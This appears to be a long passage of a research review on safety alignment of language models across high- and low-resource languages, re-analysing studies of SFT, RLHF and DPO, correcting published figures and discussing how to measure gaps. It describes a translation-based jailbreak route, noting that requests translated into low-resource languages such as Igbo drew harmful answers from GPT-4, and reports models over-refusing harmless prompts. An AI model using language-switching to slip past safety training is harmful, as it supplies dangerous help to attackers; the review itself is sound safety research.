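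| Model | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource | Attack success rate, high-resource | Attack success rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.0% | 24.8% | 25% | 20% |
| xSFT | 37.8% | 28.2% | 22% | 20% |
| xRLHF | 33.8% | 23.6% | 22% | 18% |
| Meta's chat model | 90.8% | 36.8% | 32% | 21% |

Neither xSFT nor xRLHF changed the following rate much. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the narrow subject matter of their training data, and they use Meta's chat model to show the effect of learning to follow instructions. That model's following rate rose by 57.8 points in the high-resource languages but by 12.0 in the low-resource ones. The gap grew from 8.2 points to 54.0, far more than the gap in harmful rates did.

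When irrelevant replies are counted, the safety gap reverses. For every 100 harmful requests in a high-resource language, Meta's chat model gave about 32 harmful replies, 58 refusals and 9 irrelevant replies. For every 100 in a low-resource language, it gave about 21 harmful replies, 16 refusals and 63 irrelevant replies. Someone seeking dangerous answers from the model would have had more success in Spanish than in Hausa. When its replies were relevant, the model refused less often in low-resource languages, but most of its replies in those languages were irrelevant.

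The gap in the GPT-4 test does not disappear in this way. A harmful rate of 30% and a following rate of 74% imply that about 22% of all low-resource requests got a harmful reply, compared with roughly 1% in the high-resource languages. GPT-4 could handle the low-resource languages well enough to give harmful replies in them, while Llama 2 mostly could not.

The harmful rates for individual languages are also sensitive to small changes, because so few replies were relevant. After xRLHF, the following rate in Hausa was only 10%, so every 100 requests left ten replies for calculating the harmful rate. If one of those ten were harmless instead of harmful, the rate would fall by 10 points, almost as much as the language gap for that model.

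The base model's following rates are even harder to interpret, because base models often continue the text instead of answering it. A low rate may reflect this tendency as much as poor comprehension. Shen and colleagues take the 8.2-point gap as a sign that pretraining had already left the model less able to respond in low-resource languages. But the model gave a relevant reply to 26% of requests in English and 29% in both Kamba and Hausa, and it surely did not understand Kamba better than English.

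### What Meta's chat model can and cannot show

Meta's chat model has the lowest harmful rates and the widest gap between high- and low-resource languages, so it is the main evidence that better alignment comes with a larger gap. Shen and colleagues call it "Chat-RLHF", which can lead readers to attribute the difference between it and xSFT to RLHF.

But these results are not a controlled test of RLHF against SFT, because Meta's training included both and used different data on a different scale. Any of these differences could have produced the 21.4-point gap. If Meta's examples were mostly in English, for instance, SFT alone might have had a similar effect. The comparison with the base model does show that Meta's alignment training as a whole reduced harm more in high-resource languages.

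The study's controlled comparisons are between models that Shen and colleagues trained themselves: xSFT against xRLHF, English SFT against English RLHF, and Kamba SFT against Kamba RLHF. The models in each pair share a base model, languages and a data source, but xRLHF had extra training on top of xSFT. A stricter design would also have given xSFT another 1,000 steps of ordinary SFT, to test whether extra training of any kind raised the harmful rate.

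### Translation and judging

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation errors add noise to both measures, and that they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation. The noise probably differs between languages. English needed no translation, while a bad translation of a Kamba request or reply can make a sensible answer look irrelevant, which lowers the following rate in the languages where it is already low.

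The instructions to the judge may also have raised the harmful rates. GPT-4 was told to call a reply harmful "if the model engages with the request on-topic", and harmless if the model noticed the danger and refused. If the model answered the question about getting into a neighbour's house by suggesting that the person ask the neighbour for a key, a judge that followed the instructions literally would label the reply harmful, because it is on topic and contains no refusal. The wording was the same for every language, so it doesn't necessarily favour one group, but the 30% harmful rate of Meta's chat model in English may include some good advice.

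Shen and colleagues trace the gap to the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining, partly because the gap persisted when the alignment data was balanced, and partly because a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining did slightly better after xSFT. In *Low-Resource, High-Risk*, a July 2024 Johns Hopkins press release republished by the Association of American Universities, Shen goes further, calling the lack of data in the initial training stage "the root issue". However, balancing the number of alignment examples does not balance their quality, so poor translations could also explain the gap. The press release also uses "alignment" in a different sense, for techniques that match similar meanings across languages, which the study did not test.

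### Errors in the published numbers

Several figures in the January 2024 preprint do not match its tables. The most important are the reductions in harmful rate that each kind of training produced in high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues subtracted the new rates from 80.4%, the base model's average for low-resource languages, when they should have used 77.4%. Each reduction is therefore 3.0 percentage points too large.

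| Model | High-resource reduction as stated | Correct high-resource reduction | Low-resource reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| xSFT | 23.0 points | 20.0 points | 9.8 points |
| xRLHF | 14.4 points | 11.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Meta's chat model | 44.8 points | 41.8 points | 23.4 points |

After the correction, every model still improved more in the high-resource languages. The language gaps do not change because they depend only on the final rates.

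The GPT-4 figures for low-resource languages also don't match. The text gives a harmful rate of 35% and a following rate of 80%, but the table's results for the individual languages average 30% and 74%.

The preprint also contains smaller errors. It gives the low-resource average after English SFT as 81.6%, slightly worse than the base model, but the five results behind that figure average 79.6%, slightly better than the base model. The appendix lists the base model as LLaMA-7B, from the previous generation, while the results tables list Llama 2. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which model was used.

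### How later papers repeat them

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, base much of their argument on this study. They reviewed 207 publications and argue that alignment after pretraining cannot protect speakers of low-resource languages. In their abstract, they repeat the 35% harmful rate and a 20-point drop in instruction following. They also describe the 1% baseline as the rate for English, although 1% is the rate for high-resource languages as a group.

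The paper reports a "35×" gap in harmfulness based on these numbers. With the correct average, the gap would be about 30×, but any such ratio is unstable when the baseline is so close to zero. If the high-resource rate were 2% instead of 1%, the gap would be about 15×.

Lucas and colleagues also copy the three incorrect reductions and divide each by the matching low-resource reduction. They get ratios of 1.9 for Meta's chat model, 2.3 for xSFT and 6.0 for xRLHF, and present these as evidence that gaps widen as alignment becomes more sophisticated. The correct ratios are about 1.8, 2.0 and 4.8, respectively. The larger problem is that this interpretation requires ranking Meta's chat model as the least sophisticated of the three, though it reduced harm by far the most. The ratio for xRLHF is high because its low-resource improvement was close to zero, after a stage of training that had made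 the model worse in every language.

Some of the paper's attributions are also wrong. The main text attributes xRLHF's 2.4-point improvement to Dang and colleagues, who ran a different experiment on different models. The paper opens by claiming that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese but refuses to in English. It cites Shen and colleagues for this, but their study came out a year before GPT-5.

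Faruna repeats the results for Meta's chat model, writing that RLHF reduces harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. He credits this to Deng and colleagues. The numbers roughly match the reductions that Shen and colleagues reported, but those are percentage points. The relative reductions are 54% and 29% of the base model's harmful rate.

Lucas and colleagues say that the 35-fold gap and the reward model's accuracy come mainly from one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and they call for others to replicate both results in a wider range of languages. Papers that only quote the experiment's figures do not independently confirm them.

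## How can a method that helps every language still widen the gap?

Meta's Llama 2 chat model had a lower harmful rate than its base model in all ten languages that Shen and colleagues tested. But the gap between high- and low-resource languages grew from 3.0 points to 21.4, because the high-resource languages improved more. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*, a review of health technology for families, uses the term "intervention-generated inequality" for the same pattern in public health, where a measure works better for people who already have advantages.

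### Uneven gains, no gains and losses

A safety gap can widen in three ways. Both groups can improve, but high-resource languages by more, as happened with Meta's chat model. Low-resource languages can stay the same while high-resource ones improve. SFT on English alone came close to this, lowering the average harmful rate by 11.8 points in high-resource languages and 0.8 points in low-resource ones. Low-resource languages can also get worse, which is the only case where training leaves their speakers less safe than they were with the original model.

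Group averages can hide such losses. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, using safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The model's attack success rate on MultiJail then moved in different directions across the three low-resource languages.

| Language | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
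| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% |
| **Average** | **45.6%** | **47.0%** |

After SFT, the model became much safer in Bengali, the only one of the three languages in the training data, and much less safe in Javanese, although the average changed little. The Javanese result may not be typical, because on a second benchmark, PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate in Javanese fell slightly after the same training, from 18.0% to 16.6%.

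Losses are more widespread in a basic language skill, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 in 101 languages and finds that post-training usually lowers accuracy. In the 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 3.0 points from 99.2% in English and by 7.9 points from 92.2% in Hebrew. Guessing would score 50%, so English kept 93.9% of its above-chance accuracy and Hebrew kept 81.2%. Larger models lost less, but low-resource languages still lost the largest share at every model size the paper highlights, including the largest. Google has not disclosed its post-training procedure, so these results cannot show whether SFT or RLHF caused the losses.

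### The arithmetic of partial transfer

When both groups improve, a short formula gives the size of the gap. Let H and L be the base model's harmful rates in high- and low-resource languages. Suppose training cuts the high-resource rate by a proportion e, and let t be the transfer ratio, so that the low-resource rate falls by a proportion te. The new rates are H(1 − e) and L(1 − te), and the gap between them is

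gap = (L − H) + e(H − tL)

The first term is the gap before training, and the second is the change that training makes. More effective training (a larger e) widens the gap unless the transfer ratio t is at least H/L.

For Llama 2, H was 77.4% and L was 80.4%, so H/L is 0.96. This means the low-resource languages needed 96% of the high-resource languages' proportional improvement to keep the gap from growing. With a transfer ratio of 0.5, the gap becomes 3.0 + 37.2e, so each further cut of 10% of the original high-resource rate adds 3.7 points to the gap.

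The numbers here come from averages reported by Shen and colleagues, who did not do this calculation themselves. The table compares the actual gaps with the gaps calculated from the formula, assuming a transfer ratio of 0.5 for every model.

| Model | High-resource cut (e) | Transfer ratio (t) | Gap if t were 0.5 | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xRLHF | 0.15 | 0.20 | 8.5 points | 12.0 points |
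| xSFT | 0.26 | 0.47 | 12.6 points | 13.2 points |
| Meta's chat model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 23.1 points | 21.4 points |

Meta's training passed on slightly more of its benefit to low-resource languages than xSFT did, but it left a wider gap because the benefit was about twice as large. If Meta's chat model had had xSFT's transfer ratio, its gap would have been 24.3 points instead of 21.4. The difference between the two models can therefore be explained without assuming that RLHF is especially bad at reaching low-resource languages.

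Partial transfer at the same rate can't explain the gap under xRLHF, which was 3.5 points wider than the formula predicts with a ratio of 0.5. Something else kept the low-resource languages from improving, and Shen and colleagues blame the reward model.

Two models with similar transfer ratios are not enough to establish a rule, and their ratios for individual languages can differ widely. Measured against the high-resource average, Kamba's transfer ratio was 0.05 with xSFT and 0.75 with Meta's chat model, while Igbo's was higher with xSFT (0.57) than with the chat model (0.29). The formula also doesn't explain why about half of the improvement failed to reach low-resource languages. Poor translations, too little pretraining text and alignment data mostly in English could each produce the same ratio.

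The gap cannot widen indefinitely. Once the rate of harmful responses in high-resource languages reaches zero, the gap equals the low-resource rate, and further progress can only narrow it. GPT-4 was close to that point in 2023, with harmful rates of about 1% in high-resource languages and 30% in low-resource ones.

### Counting every request

Meta's chat model gave harmful answers to about 32% of all requests in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. These shares are the harmful rate multiplied by the following rate. This reversal of the gap doesn't depend on one or two unusual languages, since the highest share among the five low-resource languages (23%, in Igbo) was below the lowest among the high-resource ones (27%, in English).

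GPT-4 still has a gap under the same calculation. The share was at least 18% in every low-resource language and no more than 2% in any high-resource one.

Counting every request also changes the comparison between Meta's chat model and its base model. The chat model gave more harmful answers per 100 requests in eight of the ten languages, all except Kamba and Hausa. In Spanish, harmful answers rose from 23 to 32 and refusals from 6 to 56, because the base model had mostly given irrelevant replies and the chat model had learned to respond to the request. Meta's training lowered the harmful rate in every language but increased the number of harmful answers an attacker could collect in most of them.

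The share of all requests that bring a harmful answer is the better guide to how much harm a model can do now, while the harmful rate shows what it tends to do when it understands. If a model avoids harmful answers because it doesn't understand the requests, that protection can disappear as the model improves. If Meta's chat model had followed requests in low-resource languages as often as in high-resource ones, and its harmful rate had stayed the same, about 52% of the low-resource requests would have brought a harmful answer.

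*AfriGuard* calls this kind of protection "incidental non-assistance" and warns that counting it as refusal can overstate a model's safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged the replies, gave Llama 3.1 8B an average language-quality score of 8.4 out of 100 in African languages, compared with 74.1 in English. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in African languages, found that the average share of harmful answers was similar in English (15.8%) and African languages (17.2%). However, the share of refusals was lower in African languages (62.7%, compared with 78.1% in English), and the share of off-target replies was higher (20.1%, compared with 6.1%).

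Some studies count invalid replies as failures, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. After Qin and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with their own method, its attack success rate in Swahili was 63.8%. That figure combines the 6.7% of replies that were unsafe with the 57.1% that were invalid. Excluding the invalid replies, as Shen and colleagues do, would give a harmful rate of about 16%.

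### Points and ratios

A gap can also be absolute (a difference in percentage points) or relative (a ratio). *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that three models refused harmful requests 87.9% of the time in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, an absolute gap of 44 points. In relative terms, refusals were twice as common in the high-resource languages, while failures to refuse were 4.6 times as common in the low-resource ones (56.1% against 12.1%).

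Health researchers have dealt with this problem for years. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* notes that the size of a relative inequality depends on whether one counts people with a disease or people without it, and advises decision-makers to be consistent. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, show that absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer in both groups.

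The same thing can happen in alignment training. With partial transfer, the ratio of low- to high-resource harmful rates grows whenever t is below 1, but the gap in points grows only when t is below H/L. If low-resource languages start out much less safe, the gap narrows in points but widens as a ratio over a wide range of t between these thresholds.

Qin and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fall within that range. The model had already been through alignment training, and its attack success rate was more than three times as high in low-resource languages. The averages below are calculated from their published MultiJail results.

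| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource attack success rate | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Low-resource attack success rate | 41.0% | 19.6% |
| Gap in points | 28.6 | 17.2 |
| Low-resource rate divided by high-resource rate | 3.3 | 8.2 |

The transfer ratio was 0.65, well above H/L, which was 0.30. This SFT could be called a success because it cut the gap by 11 points, or criticized because it more than doubled the relative gap in failure rates. In success rates, even the relative gap narrowed, since high-resource languages had 1.5 times the success rate of low-resource ones before the training and 1.2 times afterwards.

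The gap in points is the same size whether one counts failures or successes, but it doesn't show how large the difference is relative to the rates themselves. A 2-point gap means something different at 50% than it does near zero. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, which covers health services for mothers and children, treats absolute and relative measures as complementary. Publishing the rates for both groups lets readers calculate either measure.

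Neither measure captures the training's other effects. The same SFT that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct safer also severely reduced its ability, lowering its average score on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, from 48.2% to 17.7%.

### Equality by making things worse

Shen and colleagues compared eight versions of Llama 2 in ten languages. The base model, which had no alignment training, had the smallest gap between high- and low-resource languages, but it was also the most harmful on average, with harmful rates near 80% in both groups. Choosing a model only by the size of its gap would therefore favor the most harmful one.

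If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this problem, known as the levelling-down objection, in a 1991 lecture published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). He found this implication hard to accept and described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the objection to computer science, arguing that the field's default focus on strict equality has led to fairness methods that cause avoidable harm.

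Egalitarians can reply that levelling down is better in one respect but still worse overall, because equality is not the only thing that matters. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* also argues that the objection can be resisted. Even on that view, a narrower gap does not by itself justify training that makes a model more harmful in every language, as xRLHF did compared with xSFT.

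If the measure is the harmful rate, the priority view favours Meta's chat model, because its low-resource rate of 57.0% was the lowest of the eight despite the wide gap. The case is weaker if harmful answers are counted as a share of all requests. In low-resource languages, the base model gave about 20 harmful answers per 100 requests and the chat model gave about 21, so the main benefit to speakers of those languages was more proper refusals.

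These arguments assume that the people affected by a model's safety in a language are those who speak it. That makes sense when a model gives bad medical advice, but when it helps someone plan a burglary, the victim may not speak the language of the request. Someone looking for dangerous instructions can translate the request into whichever language is most likely to get a harmful answer. For this kind of misuse, the least safe language therefore matters more than the average safety across languages or the gap between them. In 2023, GPT-4 gave almost no harmful answers to requests in high-resource languages, but translating the same requests into Igbo produced a harmful answer about 27% of the time.

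## Do later safety experiments rank the methods the same way?

Later experiments give conflicting results on whether SFT or preference training leaves the wider safety gap. The answer depends on the model, the training data and sometimes a single test language, so no ordering of the methods holds in general. These experiments use only offline preference methods, mostly DPO, and don't repeat the xRLHF run of Shen and colleagues.

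### SFT and DPO on the same four models

Qin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They trained four models with SFT, DPO and five other preference methods as baselines for their own method. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. For each request, GPT-4o wrote a safe answer and one that complied with the harmful request, and SFT used only the safe answers. All four models had already had alignment training, so the results show the effect of additional safety training.

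On Qwen-3-8B, SFT had a lower attack success rate than DPO in eight of the ten MultiJail languages, but a wider gap between high- and low-resource languages. In the table's averages, the high-resource languages are English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Javanese and Swahili.

| Language | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
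| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 23.2% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| **High-resource average** | **11.1%** | **4.4%** | **8.3%** |
| **Low-resource average** | **45.6%** | **47.0%** | **44.6%** |
| **Language gap (points)** | **34.5** | **42.5** | **36.2** |

SFT widened the gap because it cut attack success by more than half in the high-resource languages but nearly doubled it in Javanese. All six preference methods also raised the Javanese rate, but only to between 21.0% and 26.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SFT and all six preference methods lowered the Javanese rate.

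The results differ for the other models. The next table shows the language gap in points, calculated from each language's published rates. The last two columns exclude Swahili.

| Model and benchmark | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, no Swahili | DPO, no Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MultiJail | 42.8 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 48.7 | 35.3 | 41.8 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
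| Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | 34.5 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 35.0 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, MultiJail | 24.1 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 34.4 | 41.4 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | 28.6 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 27.6 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

With Swahili included, SFT left the wider gap on Qwen-3 and Llama 2, and DPO left the wider gap on Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3, though two of these differences are under one point. Without Swahili, DPO left the wider gap on Llama 2 on both benchmarks, and the two methods were practically tied on Llama 3. Only Qwen-3 still had a clearly wider gap after SFT than after DPO.

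### What the Swahili results measure

Swahili has so much influence because Qin and colleagues count an invalid answer as a successful attack. Both Qwen models failed on at least 94% of Swahili requests before this training, and neither SFT nor DPO changed the failure rate much.

In one published example of such a failure, a user asks in Swahili how much to charge men for sex with their 18-year-old daughter. The original Qwen-3 and the DPO version both took this for a question about contributing money to a wedding, then repeated the same few Swahili words. Qin and colleagues label the reasoning in both cases "unsafe", although the model had misunderstood the question. After training with their own method, the model recognised the harm in its English reasoning but wrote an incoherent reply in Swahili. The Qwen results for Swahili therefore seem to reflect mainly how well the models understand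 and write the language, though the paper separates unsafe from invalid answers only for its own method.

Llama 2's results are harder to explain. SFT raised its attack success rate on MultiJail from 32.1% to 94.9% in Swahili and from 51.4% to 95.9% in Thai, though neither language was in the training data. DPO lowered both rates slightly. Qin and colleagues say that invalid answers are a serious problem only for the Qwen models in Swahili, so Llama 2's high rates would reflect real safety failures.

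The results on general knowledge give some reason for doubt. After SFT, Llama 2's accuracy in Swahili on MMMLU fell from 27.0% to 19.4%. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. But its Arabic score fell even further, to 16.7%, without a similar jump in attack success, so these results are inconclusive.

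Llama 3's low attack success rates after SFT also warrant caution. The same training cut its MMMLU average to 17.7%, compared with 41.5% after DPO, and a model that refused every request would do very well on a test containing only harmful ones.

### Judges, training time and data

Changing the judge between GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did not change how SFT and DPO compared on PKU-SafeRLHF. Averaged over ten languages, Llama 3 was safer after SFT than after DPO, while Qwen-3's scores after the two methods were within one point of each other. These averages do not show whether the gap between languages depends on the judge.

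The gap between SFT and DPO depended on training time. In the main experiment, Llama 3's average attack success rate on PKU-SafeRLHF was 5.2% after SFT and 8.6% after DPO. When Qin and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes on a single GPU, both averaged 9.2%. For Qwen-3-8B, the source of the answers mattered more than the method. Replacing GPT-4o's answers with answers from the open model Qwen3-32B raised its average attack success rate by about 2.4 points after either method, while the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points.

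Whether preference training left a wider gap than SFT also depended on the method, even on one model and one benchmark. For Llama 3 on MultiJail, the gap was 17.2 points after SFT. It was 13.5 points after rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrongly labelled pairs, and 27.3 points after SimPO, which does not use a reference model.

SFT on refusals does not reliably improve safety either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* found that it made models less safe. The paper used the same collection of training requests, XSafety, and also tested its models on MultiJail. Qin and colleagues also trained two of its three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. However, its refusals came from OpenAI's o1-mini instead of GPT-4o, and it trained with LoRA instead of updating every parameter. Either difference might explain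 why SFT harmed safety here but lowered the average attack success rate for both models in Qin and colleagues' study.

### Hausa: perfect safety scores before training

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the four models in the previous study. Before any further training, the model counted as safe on all 500 harmful Hausa requests, even though it had failed on 99% of the Swahili requests in MultiJail.

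The studies differ in their languages, requests and scoring. The Hausa study has no separate category for invalid answers, and a reply that fails to address the request can count as safe. Its judge, a Gemini model, rated the language of 96.2% of the original model's safe replies as low quality. All four trained versions scored 100% for safety, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods.

The researchers therefore measured how often the models refused 200 harmless requests, how helpful they were on those requests, and how good their refusals of harmful requests were. A middling answer gets half credit in the helpfulness and quality scores. The training set was either 3,000 translated examples that people had corrected, or those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones.

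| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness score | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse in fluent Hausa and DPO teaches it when to refuse. But in the table, the models trained with DPO scored close to the original model on all three measures, so DPO may instead have mostly undone the effects of SFT. It reduced false refusals but also removed nearly all of SFT's improvement in the quality of the Hausa.

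The extra data helped SFT, even though nobody had corrected the translations, but it made almost no difference to DPO. The researchers point out that each extra pair consisted of two safe answers of different quality, so the pairs gave DPO little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe. The study did not include a high-resource language, so it can't show which method left the wider gap.

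### Singlish: the opposite pattern of false refusals

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages, on text from local online forums. Besides SFT and DPO, they tried Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and so does not need pairs.

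The toxicity rate in the table is the share of harmful prompts that got a toxic reply, according to an automatic detector. The last column is the toxicity rate on ToxiGen, an English test about minority groups.

| Training | Toxicity, Singlish | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Toxicity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
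| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| SFT then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| SFT then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |

Adding DPO after SFT reduced false refusals in Hausa but raised them from 1.2% to 24.0% in Singlish, where DPO without SFT made the model refuse most harmless prompts. The training data explains much of this. Lim and colleagues had ranked pairs of responses only for harmful prompts, so refusing was always the preferred response in DPO. SFT and KTO also trained on harmless prompts with normal answers. When the researchers removed those examples from KTO's training data, its false refusals after SFT rose from 1.0% to 30.6%, higher than DPO's.

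Small differences in toxicity between methods could come from how the models worded their refusals. After SFT, the model refused 98.5% of harmful prompts, yet 9.8% of its replies to those prompts counted as toxic. These rates add up to more than 100%, so at least 8.3% of the replies were refusals that counted as toxic. The detector may have reacted to refusals that repeated an offensive term.

The paper's abstract also reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but in its table the toxicity rate for SFT followed by KTO fell by 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%. The 99% figure is close to the share of harmful prompts that this model refused.

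At face value, the rates show no gap between Singlish and English after SFT, and one of nearly 3 points after adding DPO or KTO. But the two tests use different prompts and detectors, so they do not properly measure a language gap. Singlish also shares so much with English that safety training may carry over to it more easily than to Hausa.

### Six larger languages in 2024

In an earlier comparison, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested DPO with and without SFT first. They trained an early version of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model from Cohere, on data in which 15% of the examples concerned safety. Native speakers wrote the test requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

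| Language | Before | SFT | DPO alone | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2% | 11.5% | 26.2% | 11.6% |
| Spanish | 33.5% | 15.6% | 24.4% | 15.1% |
| French | 31.8% | 15.5% | 21.5% | 18.4% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 12.9% | 20.4% | 12.6% |
| Russian | 28.5% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 26.9% | 14.2% | 20.7% | 15.5% |
| **Highest minus lowest (points)** | **10.3** | **4.1** | **5.8** | **6.7** |

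SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO all made the model safer in every language and narrowed the spread between languages, with SFT alone leaving the smallest spread. DPO alone was much less effective than SFT, but DPO after SFT did about as well as SFT alone, so how the two methods compare depends heavily on whether DPO starts from a model that has already had SFT. None of the six languages is low-resource, so the narrower spread does not show what would happen in a language such as Igbo.

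The figures in the paper's table work out to a 43% reduction in harm in Hindi and 58% in Arabic after SFT followed by DPO. The largest reduction, 69%, was in English. The model gave fewer harmful answers in Hindi than in English before training, but more afterwards. These results do not support the paper's claim that harm fell most in Hindi and Arabic, by 72.4% and 79.0%, or its suggestion that the methods particularly help languages with less training data.

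Aakanksha and colleagues also separated "global" harms, which people almost everywhere recognise as harmful, from "local" ones, which depend on a culture or its history. One local example is a Filipino-language request for reasons to deny education to the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines. When the safety training data covered both types, SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO gave nearly the same results. When it covered only local harms, adding DPO lowered the share of harmful answers from 10.9% to 7.6% on local requests and from 11.0% to 8.0% on global ones.

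Human judges found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did. They rated 25.6% of answers harmful after SFT, 30.5% after SFT followed by DPO, and 38.3% after DPO alone. GPT-4 ranked the three methods in the same order, but it agreed with the human judges on only 75% to 82% of the answers from these models.

### Harmless training data can open gaps too

All these experiments used data meant to make models safer. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied SFT on data unrelated to safety. They wrote 1,000 ordinary requests and answers with the help of a language model, translated them into eight languages, and trained six small chat models on one language at a time. They tested each model with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in its training language.

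After training on Portuguese data, the largest Gemma model in the main experiment, with 4 billion parameters, complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training the same model on the English version of the data hardly changed its compliance in English, so a developer who tested only the English version would have missed the problem.

The 1-billion-parameter Gemma became much less safe in nearly every test. The table shows how often it complied with harmful requests.

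| Training language | English tests, before | English tests, after | Same-language tests, before | Same-language tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |

Training on Hindi widened the gap between English and Hindi from 13.6 points to 34.8, but English was the less safe language. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models, compliance generally rose more in better-resourced languages. The rank correlation between a language's resource class and the proportional change in compliance was 0.70 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama, where 1 is a perfect match. The other four models showed weaker correlations in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

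So harmless SFT can create a safety gap in which low-resource languages are not the less safe group. Poor data may explain part of the pattern. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language, and Irish had the lowest resource class of the nine. The researchers also translated replies into English before judging them, and only 74% of those translations were accurate for Irish and Tagalog.

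Training on the same harmless examples could have opposite effects on different models. After training on Hindi, the smallest Qwen model's compliance with harmful English requests fell from 83.2% to 36.5%. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may have become less capable rather than safer. In a smaller test of larger models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama again became more compliant in English, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. Hawkins and colleagues did not try preference training, so their results can't show whether DPO would have preserved safety better. But because the effects differed between models, a ranking of methods based on one model may not hold for another.

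## Does preference training make models more helpful in every language?

Preference training usually makes models more helpful on average, even in languages missing from the preference data. In the largest comparison so far, online reinforcement learning spread its gains more evenly across languages than DPO, which is evidence against the idea that stronger methods widen the gaps between languages. But researchers have tested few low-resource languages, and some training makes models more likely to answer or reason in English.

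### DPO and RLOO in 23 languages

Multilingual RLHF had a poor record before 2024. The Okapi project (2023) applied it to 26 languages, one at a time, but Dang and colleagues note that multilingual models with no preference training later outperformed Okapi's. They investigated whether the methods or the largely translated data caused the poor results.

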